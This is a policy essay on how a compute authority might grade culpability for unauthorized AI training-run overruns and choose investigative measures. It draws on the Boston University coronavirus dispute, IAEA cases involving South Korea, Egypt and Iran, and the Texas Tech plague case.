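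Lawyers distinguish more levels of blame. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) lists those in Marx's 2001 primer for health executives: human error, negligent conduct, reckless conduct and knowing violations. A negligent lab should have noticed that it was over the cap, a reckless lab suspected it was and carried on, and a knowing violator was sure. Many statutes add *willfulness*, which often means that the violator also knew the conduct was unlawful, although the definition varies by statute. The difference between knowing and willful violations would matter a good deal in a new regime, because a researcher may know exactly how many FLOP she used and not know that a rule covers them.

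*A Just Culture in Your Organization*, a chapter of the book *Just Culture*, warns that sorting conduct by people's supposed intentions, as such ladders do, is "only apparently simple". Sidney Dekker, who wrote the book, told the Flight Safety Foundation that such sorting also gives somebody the power to assign the category. His objection is a good reason to keep that decision away from the investigators, to require written reasons and to let the lab answer. It is a weaker reason to have no categories at all, because officials without published categories would still sort the labs by instinct.

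### Five categories

The categories below combine these tools with the measurement problems of training runs. No statute or treaty uses them. They rank only culpability, so a case in any row can pose a low or high hazard.

| Category | Observable signs | Moves the case up | Moves the case down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork lapse | The run stayed within its limits, but a report was late, incomplete or wrong | Repeated errors that all obscure the same fact | The lab corrected the record unprompted |
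| Good-faith overrun | The run passed a limit; notes from the time show a sincere estimate below it; the logs are complete | Someone received a warning and carried on | The excess disappears under a counting method that the authorization allowed |
| Dispute over scope | The lab did what it planned, openly, and had a reading of the rule that permitted it | Messages show that the lab did not believe its own reading | The authority's guidance was silent or contradictory |
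| Knowing breach without transfer | Someone in charge knew that the run needed permission; the aim was a paper, a deadline or a protest; the weights stayed in the lab | Copies went to outsiders, or the lab wanted a restricted capability | The lab had reason to think that permission was on its way |
| Deliberate proliferation | The lab knowingly broke the limits and either sought a restricted capability or had a recipient for the weights | Already the highest category | The recipient was a declared collaborator, and the purpose was ordinary research |

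The hardest distinction is probably between a good-faith overrun and a knowing breach, since both labs exceeded the limit and both will apologize. Records from the time are the best evidence. Scher observes that researchers often leave a paper trail because they benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments. An unanswered message asking whether the run has passed its cap would count against the lab. A lab that suspected an overrun and chose not to check should be treated as a knowing violator, because otherwise labs would have an incentive to stay ignorant.

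Concealment can be a strong sign of bad faith, depending on whom the lab was hiding from. Academics often keep unpublished work from rivals, so a vague project name may show only that someone feared being beaten to publication. False entries in a report to the authority are much worse. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids some tactics that have few innocent explanations, such as splitting a cluster to get below the size limit or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

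Someone who violates the limits openly may still be proliferating deliberately. Scher thinks that some people who continue AI research despite a ban might publish their findings, perhaps for ideological reasons. For example, a researcher who believes that everyone should have powerful AI could post restricted weights under her own name.

In an academic front, a research project serves as cover for someone who wants the model. An investigator might notice a sponsor who pays for far more compute than the stated question needs, outside accounts with access to checkpoints, or weights copied out of the lab before anyone has drafted a paper. The group may also be unable to explain why the run had to be so large. Each of these also happens in honest labs, and most people inside a front may be honest too. The authority should therefore classify individuals as well as institutions. Nuclear inspectors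 faced the same problem over undeclared experiments in South Korea and Iran. In a single case, a student may have done nothing wrong, while her supervisor was reckless and the sponsor was a proliferator.

The authority also has to sort each case twice. It needs a *provisional* category within days, when it may have only a scheduler log and the lab's first reply. That category should support temporary measures, such as preserving the records or holding the weights, and hazard should count for more than blame in choosing them. The authority assigns the *final* category after investigators have seen the files and the lab has answered the allegations, and only this category should support a penalty or a public accusation. In the bitcoin case on NSF's supercomputers, for example, possible concealment was enough for a suspension but never led to a finding of criminal intent.

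### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

Virology has a well-documented dispute over scope. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a *chimeric*, or hybrid, coronavirus. They wanted to know why the Omicron variant was relatively mild, so they put its spike protein on the original strain and infected mice. According to Gillum and Vogel (2022) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all of them. Alarming headlines followed, and the lab and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) argued over whether the lab should have told the agency first.

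The rule in question was the P3CO framework, under which federal funders are supposed to flag proposals that could produce a new pandemic pathogen and send the most worrying to a committee in the health department. In The Brink's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), the university gave two reasons for not notifying NIAID, NIH's infectious-disease institute. It said that it had paid for the experiments itself, with federal grants contributing only tools and platforms, and that the work involved no "gain of function", meaning it did not make the virus more dangerous. The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the research.

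Emily Erbelding of NIAID saw it differently, saying in remarks quoted in Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy* that the institute would have wanted to discuss the plans in advance and could have sent them to the committee if the virus met the framework's definition. Her complaint left open whether the lab had broken a rule. The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research* reports that NIH was still examining whether its guidelines applied.

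The preprint acknowledged five NIH grants, which complicated the funding argument. Lauer (2022), NIH's deputy director for research outside its own labs, gave the university five days to explain this. NIH tells researchers to cite a grant if it paid for staff who contributed, supported the experiments or analysis, or has aims clearly linked to the work. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that three of the five citations were wrong. One grant was for studying a different viral protein, and the lab had reused a system for making virus variants that it had built for that project. Another belonged to a Florida institute whose researchers had developed a technique the lab borrowed. The third had supported shared materials, including some of the cells in the study. Waters thought the lab was right to cite the other two but should have said that they paid only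 for laboratory instruments.

Her answer suited the university, but NIH's definition of a grant's scope gives it some support. The definition covers the tools "needed to meet the grant's objectives", and the lab was using these tools for another objective. The researchers had also named the grants in public, which people hiding federal money do not usually do. Still, Waters accepted that federally funded instruments had contributed to the experiments. The university's position that money for tools creates no duty to report is defensible, but it would allow a lab full of federal equipment to do a lot of risky work without telling anyone.

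The second reason was weaker. A lab learns whether a virus has gained function by doing the experiment, so the result cannot excuse it from asking beforehand. The university said it would have stopped the work and reported any sign of gained function. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) of the *New York Times* that any research with a foreseeable possibility of enhancing such a pathogen needs review. The choice of baseline was also disputed, because the hybrid was less deadly than the original strain but more deadly than Omicron. Evaluators of an unauthorized model would also have to choose a baseline, which might be the lab's earlier models or the best ones already public.

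The rule left plenty of room for honest disagreement. The definition depends on what a virus can reasonably be expected to do in humans, and Live Science suggests that the confusion may have arisen because the researchers did not think these highly susceptible mice were a close enough substitute. According to Zimmer and Mueller, officials also did not generally apply the guidance to experiments that scientists conceived after receiving their funding. There were few precedents. NIH told Zimmer and Mueller that since 2017 the committee had reviewed only three studies that NIH proposed to fund, while *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, counts four projects. Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that the team's director told the news site STAT that it was "a murky world".

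The hazard was probably low. In Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*, the virologist Jesse Bloom calls the experiments relatively low-risk because later variants had already displaced both parent strains. Some scientists thought a formal review would have approved the work. But Syra Madad, a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, said the proposal appeared to meet the criteria for such a review. Both views can be right, because a lab can fail to seek a review that would have approved its work.

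The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recently published a study in which its scientists also gave mice a coronavirus with an Omicron spike. When Zimmer and Mueller asked about it, the agency answered a question about hazard by citing motive. It said the study fell outside the guidelines because its scientists had set out to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. Independent experts replied that good intentions do not exempt an experiment.

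On these facts, a compute authority should treat the case as a dispute over scope. The lab had local approval, it named its funders, and informed people could defend its reading of the rule. The case would have been more serious if someone had warned in an email before the experiment that NIAID would expect to hear about it. The university ended the matter on its side by promising to correct the acknowledgments and circulate NIH's guidance. *Nature* published the study in January 2023, and Achenbach (2023) recalled the confusion over who had funded it and whether it needed more oversight in *Coronavirus ‘chimera’ made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly*.

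Gillum and Vogel blame the system more than the lab. Each institution interprets federal policy for itself, and outside a few areas such as anthrax, the policies are guidelines without legal penalties. Similar disputes could easily arise over AI training, such as whether "continued pretraining" falls under the MIRI draft's lower ceiling for post-training.

### The presumption of intent in the MIRI draft

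Scher and colleagues take a blunter approach in Article II of their draft. The parties must assume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it violates the limits in Article IV and the Coalition Technical Body has not explicitly authorized it. The clause gives no way to rebut this assumption. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Read literally, the clause would make the parties assume that a student who broke the limits by adding up the wrong runs in a hyperparameter search was trying to build such an AI.

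There are serious reasons for such a rule. Motive is hard to prove, because a group with a secret purpose can give the same scientific reasons for a large run as an honest group can. The lab also holds most of the evidence, so if the authority always resolves doubts in the lab's favor, the lab benefits from keeping poor records. Motive may also hardly matter for this kind of risk. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement must prevent people from making superintelligence by accident, because nobody is sure where the point of no return lies. Finally, the treaty would bind governments that distrust one another, and without some presumption, a state could hide its program in a university and then blame the violation on a professor's overenthusiasm.

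Most of this supports treating the model as dangerous, but it does not show that the researcher had bad intent. Near the lower threshold, where models have so far appeared innocuous, a presumption of bad intent would almost always be false. It is also inconsistent with the draft's own procedure, which allows a halted run to resume with the technical body's approval, even though the researcher is presumed to have been trying to build a machine that could kill everyone. Labs would also stop reporting their own mistakes, because a professor who found an overrun in her logs would have to confess to the worst offense in the treaty, when she could delete the checkpoint instead.

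The clause makes more sense if read more narrowly. It appears among the definitions, and its main effect may be to bring unauthorized runs under Article I's ban on developing superintelligence, so that governments have to stop them. National law would then decide what happens to the researcher. Scher notes that the draft does not specify penalties in detail and that they could plausibly include prison. If a legislature copied the presumption into its criminal code, a court could convict someone without proof that they had the presumed aim.

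A rebuttable presumption could keep most of the benefit. The authority would presume that any unauthorized run above the limits was hazardous, and would halt it and hold the weights until tests showed otherwise. It would presume nothing about the lab's aim, but the lab would have a fixed period to explain the run, hand over its logs, code and checkpoints, account for every copy of the weights, and say who approved the run. If the records supported an innocent explanation, the authority would have to prove knowledge or a forbidden purpose in the usual way. If the lab falsified the records or refused to hand them over, the authority could infer a bad purpose.

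Innocent labs can lose records through disorganization, so the authority should infer guilt from missing records only if someone deleted them after the inquiry began or if the computing center's copies contradict the lab's account. A well-run front organization could still rebut the presumption by producing immaculate records. By then the authority would hold the copies of the weights it had found, so an error about motive would do less damage.

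### Reputation and base rates

If a group has declared twenty runs accurately and its logs matched every time, it has shown that it can count its compute correctly and that it reports honestly. Its prizes and rankings show neither, though they may incline officials to give a famous university the benefit of the doubt. A lab at an obscure university with the same records should get the same category, which is roughly the equal treatment Pearce and Tombs wanted for corporations and other lawbreakers. A proliferator in search of cover would also prefer a respected group, and that cover becomes more useful as authorities defer more to prestige.

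Publicity can also distort judgment. Zimmer and Mueller point out that while NIH was rebuking Boston University, it raised no public concern about several similar experiments that the government had funded, including the FDA's. Some of the difference was defensible, since a group in Texas had mostly infected cells rather than live animals, but the FDA study, like Boston University's, used mice. Inglesby told them that nobody is responsible for scanning the literature, so which experiments attract attention can depend on chance.

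An authority will misread even a good sign of guilt if it forgets how rare guilt is. Nobody knows what share of academic overruns would be deliberate, so the following numbers are invented. Out of 100 overruns, 3 are deliberate and 97 are innocent. Investigators first look for a sign, perhaps a misleading job name in the scheduler log, found in 80 percent of deliberate cases and 5 percent of innocent ones. They then look for a second, independent sign, found in 60 percent of deliberate cases and 5 percent of innocent ones.

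| Labs that show | Deliberate | Innocent | Share that is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overrun | 3 | 97 | 3% |
| The first sign | 2.4 | 4.85 | 33% |
| Both signs | 1.44 | 0.24 | 86% |

About two-thirds of the labs with the first sign are innocent, even though the sign is sixteen times as common among guilty labs, because innocent labs are so much more numerous. The odds of guilt start at 3 to 97. The first sign multiplies them by 80/5, or 16, which gives 48 to 97. The second multiplies them by 60/5, or 12, which gives 576 to 97, or about 86 percent. One sign would therefore justify a closer look at the records, but not an accusation. Scher takes a similar view of polygraphs, saying that scientists have not established them as reliable for screening, but that even a weak signal could be useful to prompt further investigation.

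The jump to 86 percent depends on the signs being independent. Suppose the second sign is a gap in the training logs. A lab might have both a misleading job name and a gap simply because it is chaotic. If half of the innocent labs with the first sign also had the second, about 2.4 innocent labs would show both, alongside 1.44 deliberate ones, and the probability of guilt would be only 37 percent. If possible, the second sign should come from a separate source, such as a cloud bill or a colleague who reports the project.

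On these numbers, waiting for both signs would also miss 1.56 of the 3 deliberate cases, slightly more than half. An authority might accept that miss rate when deciding whether to accuse a lab. It should be much less willing to wait before securing a dangerous set of weights, since holding an innocent lab's files for a few weeks does limited harm.

The same calculation can account for a lab's good record by starting from a lower probability. If only 1 in 100 overruns by groups with a long history of accurate declarations is deliberate, the first sign raises the probability to 14 percent instead of 33, and both signs together raise it to 66 percent. A good record should therefore make the authority slower to suspect a lab, but two independent signs would still make guilt more likely than not.

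## How nuclear inspectors treated undeclared experiments by scientists

In August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium four years earlier without declaring it. According to Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, most analysts had assumed that South Korea would follow the rules strictly and rein in its scientists, because it valued a clean record so highly. The case is the closest international precedent for a compute overrun at a respected university lab. The scientists said they had only been curious, and the IAEA's inspectors had to decide how much that mattered.

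Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. Each signs a safeguards agreement under which it must declare all its nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors check it. Most have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires fuller declarations and gives inspectors wider access. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to about 3 percent for a power reactor or around 90 percent for a weapon. The treaty allows enrichment for peaceful purposes if the country declares it, much as the MIRI draft would allow a mid-sized training run with approval.

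If a country breaks its agreement, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can find it in "non-compliance". The Board must then report the finding to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

### What South Korea did and when it said so

The enrichment took place at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon in the first half of 2000. The scientists vaporized uranium metal and used lasers to separate out the uranium-235. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, which averaged 10.2 percent uranium-235, with a maximum of 77 percent. About 14 scientists took part in the wider project, which included at least ten experiments with uranium from 1993 onward.

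Inspectors also learned that in 1982, scientists in Seoul had dissolved a small fuel assembly from a research reactor and tried to separate the plutonium. The assembly had contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, and South Korea estimated that less than 40 milligrams ended up in the solution. South Korean scientists had also made 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s and later used some of it in the laser experiments. An attempt to enrich uranium chemically between 1979 and 1981 had barely changed its enrichment level.

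South Korea had given the IAEA false information about the plutonium work. In May 1982 it listed the assembly as still inside the reactor, although the scientists had already dissolved it, and in 1983 it wrote the assembly off as unirradiated. Inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the site in 1997. When they raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium, and it did not do so until March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the finding.

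Inspectors had also asked to visit the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004, soon after its Additional Protocol came into force, it let them in but would not let them take environmental samples. It still said that the laser program used no nuclear material. Refusals like these are one reason to give an authority the power to inspect at short notice.

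South Korea's government said it discovered the laser enrichment in June 2004 while preparing its first declaration under the Protocol, and it informed the IAEA on August 23. It left out some of the uranium metal production, which inspectors uncovered themselves, and it described the chemical experiment only after inspectors asked about it, prompted by published sources. The laser enrichment was therefore the only major activity the government disclosed without being asked, and even that was hardly voluntary, because a new legal duty to declare had fallen due.

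South Korea then became much more cooperative. Inspectors made three visits by early November, interviewed scientists, took samples, and sealed the uranium and the main pieces of dismantled equipment. Their preliminary measurements agreed with the declared average enrichment of about 10 percent.

In its first public statement on the case, the IAEA (2004) relayed South Korea's claim that the work had gone ahead without the government's knowledge. Yet the institute that did the work belonged to the government, and its president, Chang In Soon, had personally authorized the enrichment. POGO's *Tensions Build as South Korea's Nuclear Research is Made Public* (2004) quotes him as saying, "We have no ambition beyond science." The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that researchers had tried to block inspections and cover up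 evidence. Ministers may therefore have given false assurances in good faith. A university could be in the same position if a lab director misled the office that signs its declarations. The office would be less to blame because it didn't know, but the university would still have broken the rule.

### Why the Board did not refer South Korea

In a report to the Board on November 11, 2004, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called South Korea's failure to declare enrichment and plutonium separation "a matter of serious concern". The Board agreed on November 26, in a conclusion issued by its chair (IAEA, 2004). But it noted that the quantities had not been significant, that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had taken corrective action and was cooperating actively. The Board adopted no resolution, made no finding of non-compliance and did not refer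 the case to the Security Council.

Politics also influenced the decision. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Trevor Findlay, 2015) describes a divided American government. Officials at the State Department's Korea desk did not want an ally treated like Iran. John Bolton, then an undersecretary of state, suggested that the case could be reported to the Council, and some suspected him of wanting a precedent to use against Iran. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington. It also threatened to undermine ElBaradei's bid for re-election, according to a *Washington Post* story cited by Inter Press Service.

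South Korea did face some consequences. According to ElBaradei, it was so embarrassed that it fired staff and set up a new oversight body. The IAEA's public safeguards statement for 2004 grouped South Korea, without naming it, with Iran and Libya as states that had failed to report nuclear activities. The IAEA did not conclude that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its report for 2007.

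### Egypt and Iran

Egypt's case began in 2004, when IAEA staff noticed undeclared nuclear work described in scientific publications. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) lists the undeclared items, which included 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 percent. Egyptian scientists had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories between 1990 and 2003.

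Egypt said it had been unsure of its obligations, especially for small quantities used in research. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2009), its atomic authority had told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all nuclear material in the country. The analysis considers this "an explanation but not an excuse". ElBaradei, himself Egyptian, blamed sloppiness and neglect. He had heard that officials tried to delay the first inspection because they were embarrassed and wanted to tidy the place up. In February 2005 he told the Board that the repeated failures to report were "a matter of concern", and the Board again made no finding.

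Inspectors later found particles of highly enriched uranium at the same Egyptian site. Egypt suggested that the particles had arrived on contaminated transport containers. In 2008, the IAEA declared the original issues closed, although it had not identified the source of the particles.

Iran's undeclared work was larger. According to Goldschmidt, it involved 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride for testing centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and about 830 kilograms of other uranium materials in various experiments. The program also had links to an illicit supply network in Pakistan. In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear activities and breached its obligations.

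The Board was lenient with Iran too at first. It did not refer Iran to the Security Council because Iran had just promised France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would cooperate, sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment. After disputes over the suspension, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on September 24, 2005. The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), cited a "policy of concealment" up to October 2003 and important questions still open after two and a half years of intensive inspections. It passed by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists South Korea among those in favor. The Board decided to refer Iran in February 2006, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

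| | South Korea | Egypt | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 200 mg of enriched uranium; under 40 mg of plutonium in solution; 154 kg of uranium metal | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride; 3 kg of uranium metal; 9.5 kg of thorium compounds; fuel rods at 10 percent | 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride in centrifuge tests; about 830 kg of other uranium materials |
| Duration | On and off, 1979 to 2000 | More than 20 years, up to 2003 | Many years, up to 2003 |
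| Concealment | False records in 1982 and 1983; no admission in 1999; visits refused in 2002 and 2003 | Some work published openly; no sign of a systematic policy | A "policy of concealment", according to the Board |
| Cooperation | Poor until August 2004, then active | Largely good after the inquiry began | Partial, with major questions left open |
| Alliances | US ally and party to the talks on North Korea | US partner | US adversary |
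| Result | "Serious concern", no finding | "Concern", no finding | Non-compliance finding, referral, sanctions |

### Goldschmidt's criticism and Carlson's reply

Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department during the South Korean case, thinks the Board should have found South Korea, Egypt and Iran all in non-compliance. He argues that undeclared nuclear work cannot be a minor reporting error if it continues for years or a country deliberately hides it. He accepts that Iran's case was much worse, because inspectors found no military involvement or systematic effort to evade safeguards in South Korea or Egypt. But he objects that the Board let politics and arbitrary criteria decide whether there had been a breach at all.

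The Board's lenient handling of South Korea and Egypt made it harder to rebut Iran's claim that its own referral had no legal basis and contradicted the IAEA's usual practice, though Goldschmidt considers that claim wrong. Egypt had published some of its work, but Goldschmidt points out that if publication excused a failure to declare, a country with a secret program could publish something somewhere and then claim an oversight when inspectors caught it. Likewise, publishing a paper on an unauthorized run is evidence that a lab was not hiding it, but the lab has still failed to report the run to the compute authority.

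*The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009), reposted from Inter Press Service, argues that South Korea had enriched uranium to a level that could only indicate an interest in weapons, while Iran never had. This puts too much weight on the 77 percent figure, which was the maximum in a 200-milligram batch that averaged about 10 percent. The comparison is stronger on concealment, since South Korea had also kept false records and turned inspectors away.

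In *Defining Noncompliance*, John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, rejects what he calls Goldschmidt's "rigid approach". He argues that if every breach counted as non-compliance, the Security Council would spend its time on cases with no bearing on international peace, and the term would lose its force. He wants the Board to consider whether the material or activity could contribute to a weapon, whether the country planned to scale it up, whether the breaches formed a pattern, and whether inspectors could do their work. Carlson judges that South Korea and Egypt had produced or tried to produce tiny amounts of sensitive material, but that neither had a weapons purpose or a plan to expand. By his criteria, isolated experiments that a country has stopped, explained and corrected differ in kind from a concealed program that is still growing.

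Carlson's comparison of the cases is generous to South Korea in recording no obstruction there, which is accurate only for the period after the disclosure. He also lists deliberate falsehood as evidence that a failure to declare was intentional, and the false records about the fuel assembly look like an example of it. His criteria justify a milder response to South Korea than to Iran, but they do not make the South Korean breach minor.

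### Separating the finding from the penalty

Goldschmidt and Carlson disagree more about whether to call South Korea's conduct non-compliance than about what the consequences should be. Goldschmidt did not want sanctions on South Korea. He proposed that the Board find it in non-compliance, commend its cooperation and report the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Board had done this with Libya in March 2004, although Libya had admitted to a secret weapons program. The Council welcomed Libya's cooperation, and the United States began lifting sanctions the next month. Romania's case in 1992 had also gone to the Council for information only.

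A compute authority should therefore record every breach it can prove, but vary the consequences. Each entry would give the limit, the size of the excess, the category (one of the five already described) and what the lab has corrected. A good-faith overrun might carry no penalty. The next lab to exceed its limit could then see how the authority had treated similar cases, and the authority could tell whether a lab's latest mistake was its first. Carlson's worry about trivial cases is much weaker here, because a register entry does not take up the time of a body like the Security Council.

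The authority would have to ensure that the finding didn't automatically trigger a severe penalty. Under the IAEA's rules, a finding of non-compliance is referred to the Security Council, so governments that wanted to spare South Korea a referral had a reason to avoid the finding. If labs lost their licenses for every recorded overrun, officials would be similarly tempted to call a violation a misunderstanding when they sympathized with the lab. Even a mild finding carries some stigma, since South Korea lobbied hard to avoid being grouped with Iran and North Korea. The register should therefore show the category of each finding prominently, so that nobody mistakes an arithmetic error for proliferation.

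A finding is also an opportunity to ask for improvements. Goldschmidt wanted a resolution on Egypt pressing it to adopt the Additional Protocol. Egypt is still outside the Protocol, according to APLN's *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*. It might have refused anyway, but the Board gave up a good opportunity to insist. The authority could similarly use a finding to require a lab to keep better records, even if it imposed no fine.

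Findlay doubts that any definition of non-compliance will settle the marginal cases. He would rather the IAEA keep its flexibility and publish more about each country's record. A compute authority has more reason to be flexible in choosing a remedy than in deciding whether a run exceeded its cap, because that decision mostly requires measurement.

### What uranium has that weights lack

The Board could be lenient with South Korea partly because inspectors could examine the material. They weighed it, measured its enrichment and sealed it. They also compared the declared result with a computer model of the equipment. Even destroyed evidence left traces, since the particles found in 1997 came from an experiment in 1982. Copying a file of model weights leaves no such trace in the original, so a lab that hands over its only declared copy cannot prove that there are no others. Transfer logs help,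 but they do not cover a drive that someone carried out of the building.

Uranium accounting also has gaps. In 2004 the IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because the laboratories no longer existed. But a missing copy of a model's weights is a bigger problem than a missing kilogram of natural uranium, because the copy is the complete model and the uranium is still far from being a weapon.

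The IAEA Board's remark that the quantities of nuclear material were "not significant" has no equivalent for copies of a model's weights. The closest parallel is a model too weak to do much harm, and a compute authority can establish that only by testing the model. The IAEA could take three years to reach its final conclusion about South Korea because the uranium was under seal meanwhile. A temporary hold on a model's weights would give a compute authority similar time only if it had found every copy.

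## Choosing between a letter, an inspection and a raid

A compute authority that wants to secure a model's weights has to decide early, on provisional evidence, how to approach the lab. A letter gives a dishonest lab time to copy the weights, whereas officers who arrive unannounced may get there before a copy leaves the building. But most labs that exceed the limit have probably made an honest mistake, and seizing a university's machines hurts many people who had nothing to do with the run.

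### Seven forms of entry

The table below lists measures from criminal investigation and arms control, in order from least to most forceful. A *preservation letter* asks or orders someone to keep records that already exist. The *operator* is whoever runs the machines, such as a university computing center or a cloud company. A *search warrant* is a judge's permission to search a named place for named things. Officers can sometimes carry it out quietly by copying files at a data center. A *raid* is unannounced entry by officers with power to search and seize.

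| Form of entry | What it secures | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation letter | Logs, emails and checkpoints that would otherwise expire | Some storage space | The recipient is guilty and now has a warning |
| Request for records | Bills, code, training logs and the lab's explanation | A few days of staff time | The lab holds the only copy and edits it |
| Suspension by the operator | Weights on the operator's storage; an end to the run | Lost time for one project | The operator is complicit, or copies exist elsewhere |
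| Agreed inspection | Tests of the model, interviews, a rerun from a checkpoint | Several days of the lab's time | The lab moves files first, or never agrees |
| Short-notice inspection | The same, with less time for tidying | More disruption, and a prior legal right to enter | Copying takes less time than the notice period |
| Search warrant | Named files and devices, whether or not the lab consents | Time to convince a judge; loss of privacy | The evidence is weak or the warrant names the wrong place |
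| Raid | Devices that someone would hide or destroy | Damage to bystanders and to trust | The copy left earlier, or the target is innocent |

The authority does not have to follow the table from top to bottom. If it suspects that a model is dangerous, it should usually write to the lab only after having the operator suspend the project, because any letter would also warn the lab. Even a preservation letter is safer to send to the operator, which has its own copies of the job logs and less reason than the lab to alter them.

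For a low-hazard overrun, a request for records will often be enough. Scher suggests that high-risk organizations keep an auditable record of meeting notes, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over parts of it on request. He thinks they would accept this more readily than a resident auditor, but that it gives weaker evidence. Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another of a breach can similarly start by sending a question, which the other must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days.

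An agreed inspection is probably the best way for an honest lab to clear itself, because the people who ran the training can prepare the files and explain them. It is of little use if the lab refuses. South Korea twice refused to let nuclear inspectors into its laser center, and the inspectors had no quick way to compel access.

### Challenge inspections and international warrants

A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice visit to a suspected site that one government can demand of another. Scher and colleagues modeled the version in their draft agreement on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government can ask for an inspection, or the treaty's own analysts can prompt one, but it requires credible information about dangerous AI activity and the Executive Council's approval by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may keep the site under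 surveillance and inspect the people and vehicles that leave. The requesting government and the inspected one must both approve the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the agreement. A country can face at most 20 such inspections a year, although the Council can change that number.

The consensus rule is a serious weakness because the Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either could block an inspection of its own universities. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. But according to Scher, no government has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well it would work against a host that wanted to delay.

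Twenty inspections a year would also be too few to check universities routinely in a large country, and they don't seem to be meant for that. Under the draft, domestic authorities would use their own legal powers to find small clusters, in cooperation with the treaty's inspectors. A professor with an undeclared cluster would therefore probably face her own country's police first. Challenge inspections would matter more if her government were protecting her.

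In 2026 Scher proposed international search warrants for properties, files and computers. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. He wants an international process because domestic police may be lenient with their own researchers, while foreign police may overreach. He also suggests giving short notice to reduce the risk of a tip-off. He ranks warrants below whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews as ways to find covert projects.

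A judge would allow someone other than the governments involved to decide on the evidence, which the draft treaty does not provide for. A warrant could also cover a laptop at a professor's home. But the host state's consent to the judge is itself a political decision, and a state with a secret program might never give it.

### Missing plague vials at Texas Tech

On January 13, 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech's medical school in Lubbock, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria had disappeared from his laboratory. By the next night, about 60 investigators from the FBI and other agencies had arrived at the school, the Southeast Missourian reported that week. Officials activated an emergency plan drawn up after the September 11 attacks and told local hospitals to watch for plague. CBS News' *The Case Against Dr. Butler* later described all 60 as FBI agents, which seems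 slightly exaggerated.

Agents questioned Butler for nine hours and searched his laboratory and home. They found no evidence of a break-in and decided that nobody had stolen the vials. Butler then signed a statement, with no lawyer present, that he had accidentally destroyed them before he reported them missing. He told CBS News that the agents had promised not to charge him if he signed. They arrested him for lying to the FBI. Days later, agents took computers and disks belonging to Butler, his wife and their two children, according to his lawyer, cited by the Associated Press (2003). Butler later withdrew the confession and said he did not know what had happened to the vials.

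In April 2003 a grand jury indicted Butler on 15 counts concerning the transport of plague, his statements to the FBI and his taxes. In August it added 54 more, mostly about money. These centered on an arrangement that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit described in *United States of America v. Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005). Two drug companies had paid for clinical studies through the university while also paying Butler under separate "shadow" contracts. In one study the company paid the university $2,400 per patient and paid Butler the same amount.

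The jury convicted him on 44 of the 54 money counts but only 3 of the other 15. Those three concerned a package of bacteria he sent to Tanzania without the right export permission and with a false statement on the waybill. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI, of the tax charge and of nine counts of illegally transporting plague. He said at his sentencing that the bacteria belonged to the Tanzanian government and had arrived safely, according to the U.S. District Court transcript. He received two years in prison, a $15,000 fine and an order to repay the university $38,675. According to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, he could have received nine years, but the judge took off seven.

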